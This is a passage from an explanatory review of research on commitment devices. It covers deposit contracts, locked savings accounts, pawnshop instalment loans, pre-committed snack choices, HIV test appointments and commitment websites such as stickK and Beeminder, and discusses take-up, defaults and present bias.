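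### Planning work and predicting one's own choices

Researchers also use chores to observe changes of plan. Participants decide how much work they will do on a later date and, when that date comes, decide again how much to do immediately. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger studied effort this way in 2015, over several weeks. In later experiments, participants also predict on the first date what they will choose on the second. Someone who predicts more work than they end up choosing looks naive.

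Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, doubt that a single prediction can show whether someone is naive about her later behaviour. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance she will do 50 screens of work and a 60% chance she will do fewer, with no smaller number as likely as 50. Asked for one prediction, she may well say 50. If she then does 30, a researcher who compares the two numbers will call her naive, even though she thought she would probably do fewer than 50. This might also help explain why people's single predictions don't seem to indicate who wants a commitment device.

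In the study's online survey, participants choose how much work to do a week later, from 10 to 100 screens of a task in which they drag sliders to given numbers. Forty screens pay £3.30. Participants also predict how much they will choose when the day comes, mark every amount they think possible, and give the probability of each, which provides a full distribution of their beliefs. They receive a small payment for accurate probabilities. A week later they choose again. A separate group makes the same decisions without stating any beliefs, to test whether thinking about their own uncertainty changes how people behave.

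After stating their beliefs, participants can pay to change the list of amounts of work they will later choose from. On one list, they start with all ten amounts and can remove any of them for a penny each. On the other, they start with nothing, get the first amount free and pay a penny for each one they add. Coutts and Toussaert use the two lists to measure demand for commitment and for flexibility in the same person. An agent unsure of its future choice could reasonably want some of each, for example by ruling out the smallest amounts of work while keeping several larger ones.

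The design can also identify people who pay to remove an amount they said they had no chance of choosing. A sophisticated agent with present bias has no reason to do this, but someone who dislikes having to resist temptation does, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. People may also remove such amounts by mistake or to tidy the list, so Coutts and Toussaert ask them why they did it.

They plan to recruit 1,000 British participants. They assumed, based on a pilot with 58 people, that about 30% of participants would choose less work on the day than they had planned.

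### Small payments and missing participants

In experiments like these, researchers control what people know and when they know it, so they can separate a change of preference from a change of information much better than they could in ordinary life. But the stakes are small, and a commitment device can't be worth more than the plan it protects. Someone sure to abandon 40 screens of slider work would gain only part of £3.30 by preventing it. In Coutts and Toussaert's design, the list from which people have removed options also has only a one-in-twenty chance of counting, so participants have little reason to think hard about it. Even someone with strong present bias might refuse to pay more than a few pence in such a setting, and that refusal gives little indication of what a smoker would stake on quitting.

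Longer experiments also lose participants. Augenblick and his co-authors lost between 10% and 20% of theirs. Coutts and Toussaert expect to lose 10% to 15% within a week, and plan to analyse only people who complete both surveys. Hyndman and Bisin suggest that the people who never handed in a text may have been especially present-biased. Excluding such people can leave a sample with more self-control than the group originally recruited.

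## Field trials with money at stake

A smoker who signs a deposit contract can lose months of savings, far more than most laboratory participants risk, but also has much more to gain by quitting. Field trials of these contracts compare everyone who was randomly offered one, including those who refused, with people who were not offered one.

### Smokers, dieters and gym members

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. Some could open a savings account and deposit money for six months. Those who did then took a urine test for nicotine and lost their savings to charity if they failed. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. At six months, people who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than people who hadn't. The effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months,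 when nobody had money at stake.

According to John, 66% of those who signed failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average. The contract may still have helped its users a great deal. If the offer made no difference to the 89% who refused it, the 11% who signed account for the whole 3-point rise in quitting. Signing would then have raised their chance of quitting by 3/0.11, or about 27 points. Since 34% of them passed, only about 7% would have quit without the contract.

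Kevin Volpp and colleagues tested deposits for weight loss in 2008. Their 57 participants, all obese, had 16 weeks to lose 16 pounds. One group could deposit up to $3 a day, which the researchers matched and topped up. Participants in this group received the money only for days when they met their weight target. They lost 14 pounds on average, compared with about 4 in a control group that only had monthly weigh-ins. A third group, which had a daily lottery instead of a deposit, lost 13. Seven months after the start, the deposit group was 6 pounds below its starting weight and the control group 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 57 had volunteered for a study in which they might have to make deposits, so the trial reveals little about how many dieters would want to make them.

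Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor used a deposit contract to make the effect of a reward last longer. In their 2015 study of about 1,000 employees of a large American company, some employees earned money for each visit to the company gym for four weeks. When the payments stopped, half of this group could stake their own money on visiting the gym at least once every 14 days. Only 12% did, staking $58 on average, with a maximum of $300, and 63% of them kept the contract. The payments alone had little lasting effect, but in the group also offered the contract, attendance was detectably higher even several years later.

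That result is unusual. In *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives*, a 2026 review, Lipman, de Buisonjé and van der Swaluw report that the effects of incentives typically decline within about three months of the money stopping. They suggest using incentives where a short-term change in behaviour is enough, as with vaccination or quitting smoking during pregnancy, or paying for long-term support.

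### Strong contracts that few people sign

The average effect of an offer depends on how many people accept it as well as on how well the contract works. If the offer does nothing for those who refuse,

effect among all those offered = take-up × effect on users.

A 2015 trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues shows how much take-up can matter. It compared deposits with plain rewards for quitting smoking among 2,538 people, mostly employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. In the reward programmes, people could earn $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months. In the deposit programmes, they first put down $150 of their own money, then got it back with a further $650 if they succeeded.

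| Programme | Take-up | Not smoking at six months, among all those offered |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | 6.0% |
| Deposit plus reward | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Reward only | 90.0% | 15.7% |

Among everyone offered a programme, rewards raised the quitting rate by 9.7 percentage points and deposits by 4.2. Dividing these effects by the share of people who accepted each offer reverses the order, with deposits raising the quitting rate among those who accepted by about 31 points and rewards by about 11. Part of that gap arises because people willing to risk $150 of their own money differed from those who would accept only rewards. When Halpern and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the effects on people who would have accepted either programme, deposits still raised the quitting rate by 13 points more than rewards did.

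If new users responded as strongly as existing ones, the deposit programmes would have needed a take-up of about 31% to match the rewards. The required take-up may be higher, because people who have to be persuaded to make a deposit could be less determined to quit.

Most contracts that put people's own money at risk fall short of that figure. *Who Chooses Commitment?* includes a survey of published studies, in which average take-up was 22% for penalty contracts that people funded themselves and 47% for those that researchers funded. Lipman and colleagues add that people with lower incomes and less education seem less likely to sign deposit contracts, even though they often have higher rates of smoking and other unhealthy habits. A programme could therefore help its users and still widen the health gap between rich and poor.

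Letting people agree to a deposit contract well before they have to pay the deposit might raise take-up. J-PAL's *Commit to Quit* describes a trial in Chicago in which some smokers can agree a month ahead to sign a deposit contract. Others can sign one immediately, and another group can agree to a later contract only after turning down an immediate one. The trial measures whether people are still not smoking six months after the programme ends.

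### A savings plan with a penalty the client chose

John paired a model of savings penalties with a trial of 913 people in the southern Philippines. Surveyors went door to door near two branches of a rural bank and interviewed whoever managed the household's money, usually the mother. About a week later, a marketer helped each person plan for a large expense such as school fees or house repairs. The plan set a goal, a date three to six months away and a regular deposit. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household's weekly income. Everyone could also have an ordinary savings account with 100 pesos already in it.

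The marketers offered half the sample an account that made the plan binding. If a client fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity and returned whatever was left. Clients chose the penalty, but it had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for goals above 2,500. Their opening deposit had to be at least as large as the minimum penalty, so that the bank could always collect that much. This deposit was due a week after signing, and 45 of the 159 clients who signed never paid it. The other 114 were 27% of those who received the offer.

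By the goal date, the offer to make the plan binding had raised savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos, about $10, after subtracting penalties. People in the control group, who got the plan and the ordinary account but not this offer, had saved an average of 27 pesos. Another quarter of the sample could open an account that blocked withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and that offer raised savings by 148 pesos. John estimates that the binding plan raised savings by 1,392 pesos among those who took it up. She found no sign that they had moved money from elsewhere, though her survey data on other savings are too noisy to rule it out.

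Few clients had a result close to the average. Fifty-one of the 114 completed every deposit. The other 63, or 55%, defaulted and incurred penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Of these, 35 never made a second deposit, and 31 lost everything they had put into the account. The penalties went to charity, but the successful clients could in principle have compensated the others for them if reaching the goal was worth at least 223 pesos to each successful client, about 8% of their average goal.

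#### Whether the penalties were too small

About 80% of the clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John thinks this is because many of them knew they needed help to save but underestimated how much. The timing of the defaults supports her view that bad luck wasn't their main cause. If emergencies had been responsible, the defaults should have been spread over the months of saving, but 31% of the clients stopped right after the opening deposit. In the final survey, people reported only about 3 emergencies per 100 people per week. A tropical storm hit the region in December, but by then 41 of the accounts were in default.

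John also tried to measure which clients were naive about their own present bias. She asked everyone to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and classed 17% as present-biased because they were less patient when the earlier payment was due today than when it was a month away. She then asked clients to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. She took a larger gap between the two answers as a sign that a present-biased client was aware of the bias.

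Among present-biased people, each extra voucher in that gap was associated with a chance of signing about 7 percentage points lower and, among those who signed, a penalty about 23 pesos higher. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign and then default. These results all fit John's model.

The evidence is thin, however. Only 22% of the defaulters, about 14 people, counted as present-biased. The test may have missed others, since more than a third of the sample chose the earlier payment every time, which gave no sign of whether their patience changed. It is also unclear what clients who chose the minimum penalty believed. They could have thought 20 pesos would be enough, thought they needed 150, or liked the savings plan and wanted as little penalty as possible. And because John didn't assign penalties at random, the trial can't show that higher ones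 would have prevented the defaults.

Other mistakes could have produced the same pattern. Clients with little say over household spending defaulted more often, perhaps because they hadn't expected their families to object to the weekly deposits. Those who opened accounts were also more optimistic than others about their future income, though the defaulters' forecasts were no worse than the successful savers'. Distance from the bank didn't predict default. John's paper reports that present bias and household bargaining power both did, although *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022), a discussion by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that worked on the trial, states that nothing she measured predicted default.

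Many clients seem to have learned from the experience. When John later offered them the account again, 71% of the defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plans. Some of the successful savers who declined may have had nothing else to save for.

#### Following through in other trials

Failure rates like these are common. The table shows John's results and those she collected from other trials. Two of the trials were in India. In one, patients with high blood pressure could pay in advance for check-ups. In the other, data-entry workers could choose a daily output target and accept half the usual rate of pay if they missed it.

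| Contract | Loss on failing | Take-up | Signers who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking, Philippines | Savings in the account | 11% | 34% |
| Visit the gym at least every 14 days, US | $58 on average | 12% | 63% |
| Attend prepaid check-ups, India | 90–135 rupees | 14% | 34% went at least once |
| Make regular deposits, Philippines | 150–300 pesos | 27% | 45% |
| Meet a daily work target, India | Half the day's pay | 36% | 97% |

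People who break a contract aren't always worse off for having signed it. Someone who fails a nicotine test may still have cut down on smoking. But John's savers gained little from a failed attempt, because most defaulted so early.

The data-entry workers were the exception. Their employer set a large penalty, and they chose cautious targets. Innovations for Poverty Action suggests that they used the contracts to maintain their usual output and avoid going home early, and that commitments may work better for maintaining good behaviour than for improving it. The employer's penalty could also explain the difference, since the workers couldn't choose one that was too small.

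### Contracts to go to the gym more, or less

*Who Chooses Commitment?* describes a larger experiment that Royer, Stehr and Sydnor later ran with Mariana Carrera and Dmitry Taubinsky. They tested whether the people who accept commitment contracts are the ones who know they need them. The participants, 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, answered questions online, and the researchers then recorded their visits for four weeks.

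Participants expected to go 11.5 times in the four weeks without payment, but those who received no payment went 7.2 times. People were overconfident on average, though they also seemed to know they wouldn't go as often as they would like. Carrera and colleagues measured this awareness by asking how much participants would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times, and is happy with that, should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she presumably wants the reward to change her behaviour. By a cautious estimate, participants would pay $1.78 for each additional visit they expected a reward to produce, on top of the reward itself.

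The researchers then let participants choose between $80 for certain and a commitment contract that paid $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times. The contract could only cost them money, but 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. The researchers gave some participants the 12-visit contract at random. Among people who had wanted it, the contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits, though 35% missed the target and got nothing.

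Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse contract, which paid the $80 only if the participant went 11 times or fewer. About a third of participants accepted a contract to go less often. As mentioned in the first section, nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. This overlap occurred even when both contracts had the same cutoff, and people who accepted either one were more likely to accept the other. Wanting to exercise more can't explain why someone would agree to both. The figures above are therefore weaker evidence that people know about their self-control problems and that contracts help than they would be in most studies.

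The 12-visit contract also raised attendance by 4.0 visits among people who had turned it down, so it was not noticeably more effective for those who chose it.

#### Why information lowered demand

Before making these choices, some participants saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. They became less optimistic and would pay more for rewards that changed their behaviour, as expected if they had become more aware of their bias. But they were 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract to go more often. Showing only the graph had no effect on forecasts or choices.

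The fall in demand makes sense if getting to the gym is harder on some days than others. A participant who becomes more aware of her bias sees more reason to want help, but also a greater risk of missing the target and losing the $80. Carrera and colleagues show that, with enough uncertainty, the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit. Someone who turns down a contract may therefore be more aware of her bias than someone who signs it.

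Participants had an estimated average β of 0.55 but behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. The enhanced information lowered the believed value to 0.78 and barely changed the actual one. People who accepted contracts had similar values to everyone else.

#### Subsidies or contracts

Carrera and colleagues used these estimates to calculate whether the contracts made people better off on a long-run view. Participants who accepted the 12-visit contract were worse off by an average of $18.69. They exercised more, but some missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off visits in the early weeks and had to make them up at the end, even on days when going was very inconvenient.

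The contract did slightly more good than harm overall, if the forfeited money counts as a gain to whoever keeps it. But a subsidy of $1.90 a visit for everyone would have produced the same average rise in attendance, 1.2 visits per person, with less effort. A subsidy gives the same encouragement every day and reaches people who would never sign a contract. The best subsidy was calculated to be $7.54 a visit.

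A gym member can sign a side bet with her own money, but a subsidy has to come from an employer, an insurer or a government. The comparison treats the subsidy as a transfer that costs society nothing, but funders care how much they spend. Lipman and colleagues describe a Dutch health insurer whose exercise rewards became so expensive, partly because many users were already active, that it overhauled them. Carrera and colleagues' results are therefore more useful to a policymaker choosing between programmes than to one person deciding whether to bind herself.

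#### What take-up can reveal

When few people want a contract, mistakes tend to raise take-up, because more people can wrongly accept than wrongly refuse. In an example from *Who Chooses Commitment?*, 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Nine in ten of those who want the contract accept it, which is 4.5% of the population, and one in ten of the others accept it by mistake, which adds 9.5%. Take-up is then 14%, but only about a third of those who sign want the contract. People may also accept because they like saying yes.

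Participants' other answers suggest that they mostly understood the contracts for going less often. Those who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet a minimum and less likely to stay below a maximum. Almost all participants passed the attention checks, and 95% answered two numerical questions correctly. People also didn't accept the contracts to go less only because they rarely went anyway, since those who expected to exceed the limit by two to four visits accepted almost as often as everyone else.

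Take-up is still a doubtful measure after excluding people who accepted both contracts. Just over half of those who accepted a contract to go more remain, and they were no more willing than others to pay for rewards that would change their behaviour. In 2024, Brodeur reproduced the study's analysis and confirmed all its main results, but did not repeat the experiment.

A better defence is based on the stakes. Participants were risking $80 that the researchers had just offered them, and they answered many similar questions in one sitting. A smoker who pays into an account for six months has more reason to think about the contract and more chances to stop paying. In the survey of earlier studies, people risked their own money less than half as often as they risked the researchers', which fits the idea that people accept contracts less casually when the losses are real. But the studies differed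 in many other ways, and Carrera and colleagues leave open how far larger stakes would reduce mistakes. John's trial suggests that larger stakes don't eliminate mistakes, since most of her clients defaulted even though they were risking their own money and had a week to reconsider.

### Weaker commitments

If strict contracts deter some people and cost others money, a looser arrangement might do more good overall. Karlan and Linden (2025) tested this in *Loose knots* with schoolchildren in Uganda who were saving for educational expenses. Some children received their savings as a voucher for school costs, and others received cash to spend on anything. The cash group saved more. When the researchers also reached out to parents, families in the cash group spent more on school supplies, and the children's test scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations. The voucher account brought no such gains,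 and neither account affected attendance or enrolment.

Karlan and Linden studied savings accounts with no penalty for failing, so their result doesn't show how a weaker deposit contract would perform. In a trial in Malawi, published in 2025, Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues offered men at high risk of HIV either an ordinary appointment for a test or a contract under which the men would lose their own money if they didn't get tested. Appointments more than doubled the testing rate, and the effect was concentrated among men who had shown that they wanted a commitment device. Most of the men who chose the contract lost their money.

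## Field trials that remove or restrict options

A deposit contract lets people lapse if they pay, while other devices try to remove the option to lapse. Bryan and colleagues list some homemade ones, such as cutting up credit cards, keeping no alcohol in the house and drinking through a straw to avoid gulping. These make the unwanted act harder but not impossible. Someone with no alcohol at home can still go out and buy some, and a straw only makes it awkward to drink fast.

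If people can get around a restriction, the effort of doing so deters them in the same way as the stake in a side bet, and either one fails if it is too small. Researchers testing a restriction therefore have to find out what people did instead.

### A bank account that blocks withdrawals

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a target date or amount when they opened the account, and they could not change this goal or withdraw any money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added feature. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required proof, such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

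Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned 1,777 current and former clients of the bank to three groups. About half were assigned a visit from a marketer, who talked about saving, helped them set a goal and offered them the account. A quarter were assigned the same visit without the offer, to test whether the visit alone encouraged saving, and the rest got no visit. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely than other women to open one, but there was no clear difference among men.

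After a year, savings at the bank had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group without a visit, a difference equal to 81% of what clients had held at the start. The evidence that the lock caused this growth is limited. The difference was only marginally significant, and the gain over people who got the visit alone was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. A few large savers can distort such averages, but the offer also raised the share of people whose savings grew at all. That share was about 10 percentage points higher than with no visit and 6 points higher than with the visit alone, and both differences were significant.

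Except in emergencies, the account stopped clients from withdrawing money they had already deposited, but it did not require any deposits after the first 100 pesos. Half the accounts still held exactly that much a year later. Only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount had reached it. Clients with a date goal rolled over 109 of the 110 accounts that had come due. This might mean that they liked being bound, but rolling over an account that holds only 100 pesos is weak evidence of that.

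The bank also sold clients a locked box for collecting small change at home and kept the only key. Most account holders bought one. The box was easy to break open, so it made spending the change awkward without preventing it.

#### What happened later

A follow-up paper, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), found that after 32 months the gain in savings had fallen to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Only 13% of account holders had used the money for the purpose they originally named, and even the keenest users did not keep using the account for new goals after the first year.

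The bank had not kept promoting the account, so people may have drifted back to their old habits. They might also have moved their money to other products that lock it away, such as fixed deposits, but there was no sign of this in their total savings at the bank, which include fixed deposits. Or clients may have found that they had saved more than they wanted to. Ashraf and colleagues doubt this, because people who had received the offer were more likely than others to say that they regretted spending and wished they had saved.

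Family pressure may also have played a part. One woman who missed her goal said that her husband "would not let her save", and another said that she always fought with her husband about not being able to withdraw money in an emergency. The offer had increased the say in household decisions of married women who had started with little, and their households bought more goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. For these women, the lock may have kept relatives, as well as the women themselves, from spending the money. Husbands may eventually have found other ways to regain control of it.

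Ashraf and colleagues also used the one-year survey to check whether people had got around the lock by running down other savings or borrowing. They found no sign of either, but their figures for savings at other banks were so imprecise that they could have missed a sizeable shift. The accounts with an amount goal also had a loophole. A client who had saved 600 pesos towards a goal of 1,000 could borrow 400 from a friend for five minutes, deposit it, withdraw the full 1,000 and repay the friend. There was no evidence that anyone did this.

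### The pawnshop experiment

Clients could refuse the savings account, and 72% did, so the trial does not show how it would have affected them. They may have been the clients who needed it least or most. McIntosh, Meza and colleagues (2023) found a way to distinguish these possibilities, using loans at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City, in *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing*.

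At the pawnshop, a borrower hands over gold jewellery and receives 70% of its gold value in cash. Interest is 7% a month, and she has 90 days to repay, plus 15 days' grace. She can pay any amount at any time, and the shop sends no reminders. If she has not repaid in full or renewed the loan by the end, the shop keeps the jewellery and any payments she has made. Among borrowers with this ordinary loan, 44% lost their jewellery.

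McIntosh and colleagues designed an alternative to the ordinary loan with the same interest rate, size and term, but with three monthly instalments. Borrowers who missed an instalment owed a fee of 2% of that instalment, roughly the cost of a trip to the branch. This is a mild commitment device, since borrowers could still pay late or not at all. Each day, a computer randomly assigned each branch to offer only the ordinary loan, only the instalment loan, or a choice between them, so some borrowers could not take the ordinary loan. Staff explained the terms to clients and asked them to explain them back.

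Only 11% of the borrowers who had a choice picked instalments. The table shows the average cost of a loan in each group, including interest and fees. For borrowers who defaulted, the cost also includes any of the loan they had already repaid and the amount by which the jewellery was worth more than the loan.

| Loans on offer that day | Who got the instalment loan | Average cost to borrowers |
|---|---|---|
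| Ordinary only | Nobody | 942 pesos |
| Either | The 11% who chose it | About 930 pesos |
| Instalments only | Everybody | 759 pesos |

#### What three groups can reveal

The computer assigned the days at random, so in every group about 11% of borrowers were people who would choose instalments if they could. The first two groups differ only in which loan those people got, so the whole 12-peso gap must come from them, a saving of about 12/0.11 = 110 pesos each. The last two groups differ only in which loan the other 89% got, and the gap there is 171 pesos. The people who would turn instalments down therefore saved about 171/0.89 = 192 pesos each when they had to use instalments.

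This reasoning assumes that the instalment loan affects a borrower the same way whether she chose it or had no alternative. That assumption would be doubtful for drug rehabilitation, where a patient may respond badly to coercion. It is more plausible for a loan, and McIntosh and colleagues found nothing in their data that contradicted it.

The estimate for people who turned down instalments is fairly precise. So few people chose them that the estimate for that group is almost useless, with a margin of error of more than 1,000 pesos in either direction. The experiment therefore can't show which group gained more. Rough estimates for defaults show a larger reduction among the choosers, at 37 percentage points against 4 for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment does show that many people who turned down instalments would have benefited from them. Making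 the offer voluntary missed nearly all of that benefit, and the group with a choice had no detectable saving overall.

#### How the instalments saved money

After adjusting for branch and day of the week, McIntosh and colleagues estimated that having to use the instalment loan cut borrowers' costs by 204 pesos, or 22%. It lowered the default rate by 6.6 percentage points and the annual cost of borrowing from 57% to 46% of the loan. Most of the saving, 157 pesos, was interest that borrowers avoided by paying sooner. They also lost 79 pesos less in jewellery, but late fees added 32 pesos to their costs.

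The instalments seem to have made borrowers decide earlier whether they would get their jewellery back. The worst result for a borrower is to make some payments and then lose the jewellery anyway. This happened to 12% of those with the ordinary loan, but only about 5% of those with the instalment loan.

#### Why so few borrowers chose them

Present bias doesn't seem to explain the low demand. Among people who would have refused instalments, those whose survey answers suggested present bias gained less than the others, although the survey's few hypothetical questions are a crude test. Overconfidence fits much better. Someone who is sure that she will repay on time has no reason to want instalments. Before borrowing, 72% of the people surveyed said that they were certain to recover their jewellery, and the average estimate of the chance of doing so was 92%. Only 43% of borrowers had recovered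 it when the study ended. Nearly all the benefit to people who would have refused instalments went to those who had been certain.

Borrowers who had used the instalment loan and later returned on a day when clients could choose their loan were no more likely to pick it than other returning clients, though there were too few of them to settle the question. The lender had little reason to persuade borrowers to choose the instalment loan, because it earned about 30% of the jewellery's value on a default and about 16% on a fully repaid loan.

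McIntosh and colleagues conclude that lenders or regulators should consider making instalments standard. Using a statistical model of who gains, they estimate that 93% of the refusers belonged to groups that would save money on average, though some members of those groups could still lose. Without such a model, the data show only that at least 23% of borrowers gained.

These borrowers also care about more than cost. Most had pawned their jewellery because of an emergency, and they may have needed the freedom to pay late. But the savings held up when McIntosh and colleagues counted a day's minimum wage as a cost of each visit to the branch, and when they assumed that refusers were impatient enough to discount the future at 1,000% a year.

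Borrowers could have avoided the instalments by going to another pawnshop, or paid them by pawning a second item. The branches made just as many loans on instalment-only days as on ordinary days, so few people can have left without a loan. Repeat pawning also did not clearly rise during the 90 days when the instalments were due. But the lender's records would not include loans from relatives or rival shops, so some borrowers may have paid on time by going into debt elsewhere.

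### Choosing a snack in advance

Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026), in *When choice matters*, also overrode people's decisions about whether to be bound. Their participants, members of a long-running study in Peru, would need a snack after a blood test. The day before, they could commit to a particular snack, healthy or unhealthy, or wait and choose on the spot. Favara and colleagues gave a random subset of participants reasons for committing in advance, but this had no significant effect on what those participants decided. Overall, 68.5% wanted to commit.

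The researchers then randomly divided the participants again. One group got what it had asked for, and the other got the opposite, so people who had wanted to commit had to choose on the spot. Having to do so made healthy choices less common among those who had chosen to commit to a healthy snack, and more common among those who had chosen to commit to an unhealthy one.

Any effect had to run in these directions, because everyone held to a healthy snack gets one, and letting them choose again can only lower the share who do. The reverse is true of people held to an unhealthy snack. The finding still shows that enough people changed their minds overnight, in both directions, to make a measurable difference. The standard account of temptation fits people who commit to a healthy snack and then want a sweet one, but not people who commit to a sweet snack and then pick a healthy one. A commitment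 device would have kept the second group from eating better, so a clinic that offered advance choice to everyone would help some people eat well and lock others into eating badly.

The people who want to commit may not be the ones who most need to. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study by Sadoff and colleagues, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, in which the people whose food choices were most inconsistent over time were the least likely to want commitment.

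The Peruvian participants who chose to commit, and whose choice was carried out, could not switch snacks. But the restriction covered only the snack that the researchers provided, so they could still buy something else afterwards.

### Appointments

An appointment removes no options. The Malawi trial from the previous section, reported in *Appointments* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2021), compared appointments for HIV tests with contracts that put participants' own money at stake. The researchers recruited 1,232 men in bars in the city of Zomba, where clinics test people free and without appointments. One group could book a test within the next two months, at a clinic, date and time of their choice. Those who booked got a phone reminder two days before and could reschedule. A second group could stake $1.38, a little less than an average day's income, on getting tested. A third group could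 do both, and a fourth could do neither.

| Offer | Increase in testing, from 11% with no offer |
|---|---|
| Money at stake | 8 percentage points |
| Appointment | 16 percentage points |
| Both | 18 percentage points |

About half the men wanted the contract, and 59% of those who got one lost their money. Two-thirds of the men who could book an appointment did so, and the appointment raised testing among them by 23 percentage points.

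Reminders explain part of this. Hardly any men without appointments came for a test after the first couple of weeks, while men with appointments kept coming until late in the study, including some who had missed their original date. But 67% of those who got tested after a reminder came on the exact day of their appointment, whereas reminders alone would have brought men in on various days after the call. Shorter waits can't explain this, because the clinics were rarely busy.

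Derksen and colleagues think the men also felt obliged to turn up, because missing an appointment wastes staff time and people may comment on it. The trial did not vary reminders and social pressure separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Men who had wanted a contract but could only book an appointment did almost as well as similar men who got both. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, therefore describes appointments as substitutes for stricter devices.

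An appointment makes it awkward to stay away, but a man who misses it loses no money. A test at any clinic fulfilled the commitment. Derksen and colleagues recorded visits at all 11 clinics in and around the city, so men who went to a different clinic still counted as tested.

### When a way out helps

Removing an option completely is not always best, because it also binds people on days when keeping to the plan would be a mistake. A way around the restriction can help if using it takes enough effort to deter people on ordinary days, but not when they have good reason to abandon the plan. A well-chosen stake works the same way. Leakage does harm when escape is so easy that people also use it on ordinary days.

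Ideally, a commitment would be easy to escape in an emergency and hard to escape at any other time. The Philippine bank's exceptions came close, because a hospital bill is easy to produce for a client with a sick child but not for one who wants a new television. But borrowing from a friend for five minutes is just as easy whatever the money is for.

People can often get around limits on their phone use. A daily app limit that the owner can dismiss with a tap is little more than a reminder. If somebody else holds the password, the limit is stricter, but the owner can still open the same website on a laptop or move to a similar app. A trial that counted only the minutes spent in the restricted app would miss that use and overstate the benefit. Ashraf and colleagues avoided the equivalent mistake by measuring clients' total savings at the bank, not just the balance in the locked account.

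The biggest weakness in the savings trial was that nothing stopped clients from spending money before they deposited it. John tried to close that gap with penalties for missed deposits, but most of her clients defaulted. The pawnshop closed it by offering only instalment loans on certain days. Clients didn't know which loans were available until they arrived, so they could do little to plan around the restriction. If one chain offered only instalment loans all the time, borrowers who were sure they would repay could learn to take their gold to a competitor.

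## Devices in everyday use: contract platforms, gambling bans and medical directives

In the trials described so far, researchers set the terms and tracked the people who declined. Outside trials, people find a device themselves, and its operator rarely learns what happens to those who leave or never join.

### Contract websites

stickK, the website Ian Ayres co-founded, takes no deposit. Under stickK's *Terms and Conditions of Commitment Contract* (2024), clients choose a goal, a reporting schedule and an amount to lose in each period, and hand over their card details. stickK charges the card only if they fail. They must also confirm that their stakes add up to less than a tenth of their annual income.

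stickK no longer accepts new contracts that send the money to a charity or a friend. The recipient is now either stickK itself or an "anti-charity", an organisation whose views the client opposes. stickK keeps half of whatever clients forfeit to anti-charities, so in both cases it earns money when they fail.

stickK's clients can appoint a referee, such as a spouse or boss, and a referee's report of failure overrides the client's own report of success. stickK doesn't check whether referees are right or who is using their accounts. According to stickK's *FAQ*, a referee may take the client's word, and clients who choose "On Your Honor" have no referee.

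On stickK, a missing report counts as a failure after 72 hours, or 24 hours if the client reports daily, even if the client had no internet access. To cancel a contract, a client needs a doctor to fax in a signed medical excuse. stickK can also cancel contracts that it considers unhealthy, illegal or inappropriate. Under the terms, a healthy client who has changed her mind cannot cancel.

Beeminder, a rival service, plots a user's progress on a graph, charges the user for ending up on the wrong side of a line, and keeps the money. Beeminder's *How much do I pledge on my goals?* explains that the stake normally starts at $5 and rises after each failure to $10, $30, $90 and so on, up to a cap that the user sets. The highest level is $7,290.

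Rising stakes partly solve the problem of people who stake too little. A Beeminder user who needs $90 at stake but doesn't know it will pay $5, $10 and $30 first, a total of $45, and then start to comply. But a user whose cap is too low could go on paying indefinitely. John's savers had only one chance to choose a penalty.

Beeminder is more forgiving than stickK about exceptions. According to its help page *What happens when I derail?*, Beeminder emails users a "legitimacy check" 24 hours before charging them. They can have the charge cancelled if they reply that the failure was a technical error or otherwise not a real one. People who expect to abuse this can turn on a "No-Excuses Mode".

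Users can also lower their stakes, but the change takes effect only after a week. Since April 2026, Beeminder has let them drop several levels after a single wait. The delay makes sense under present bias because the agent in the running example still wants to do the task a week ahead, and wants to escape only on the day itself, when it is too late. It would ask for release a week early only if the task were no longer worthwhile on its long-run view.

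The two companies disagree about who should get the money. A post on Beeminder's blog, which acknowledges a conflict of interest, argues that anti-charities harm the world and that paying a harmless third party would also motivate people. The post is also sceptical of good charities as recipients, because few people would work hard to avoid giving to one unless the amount was more than they could afford.

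#### What the platforms' records show

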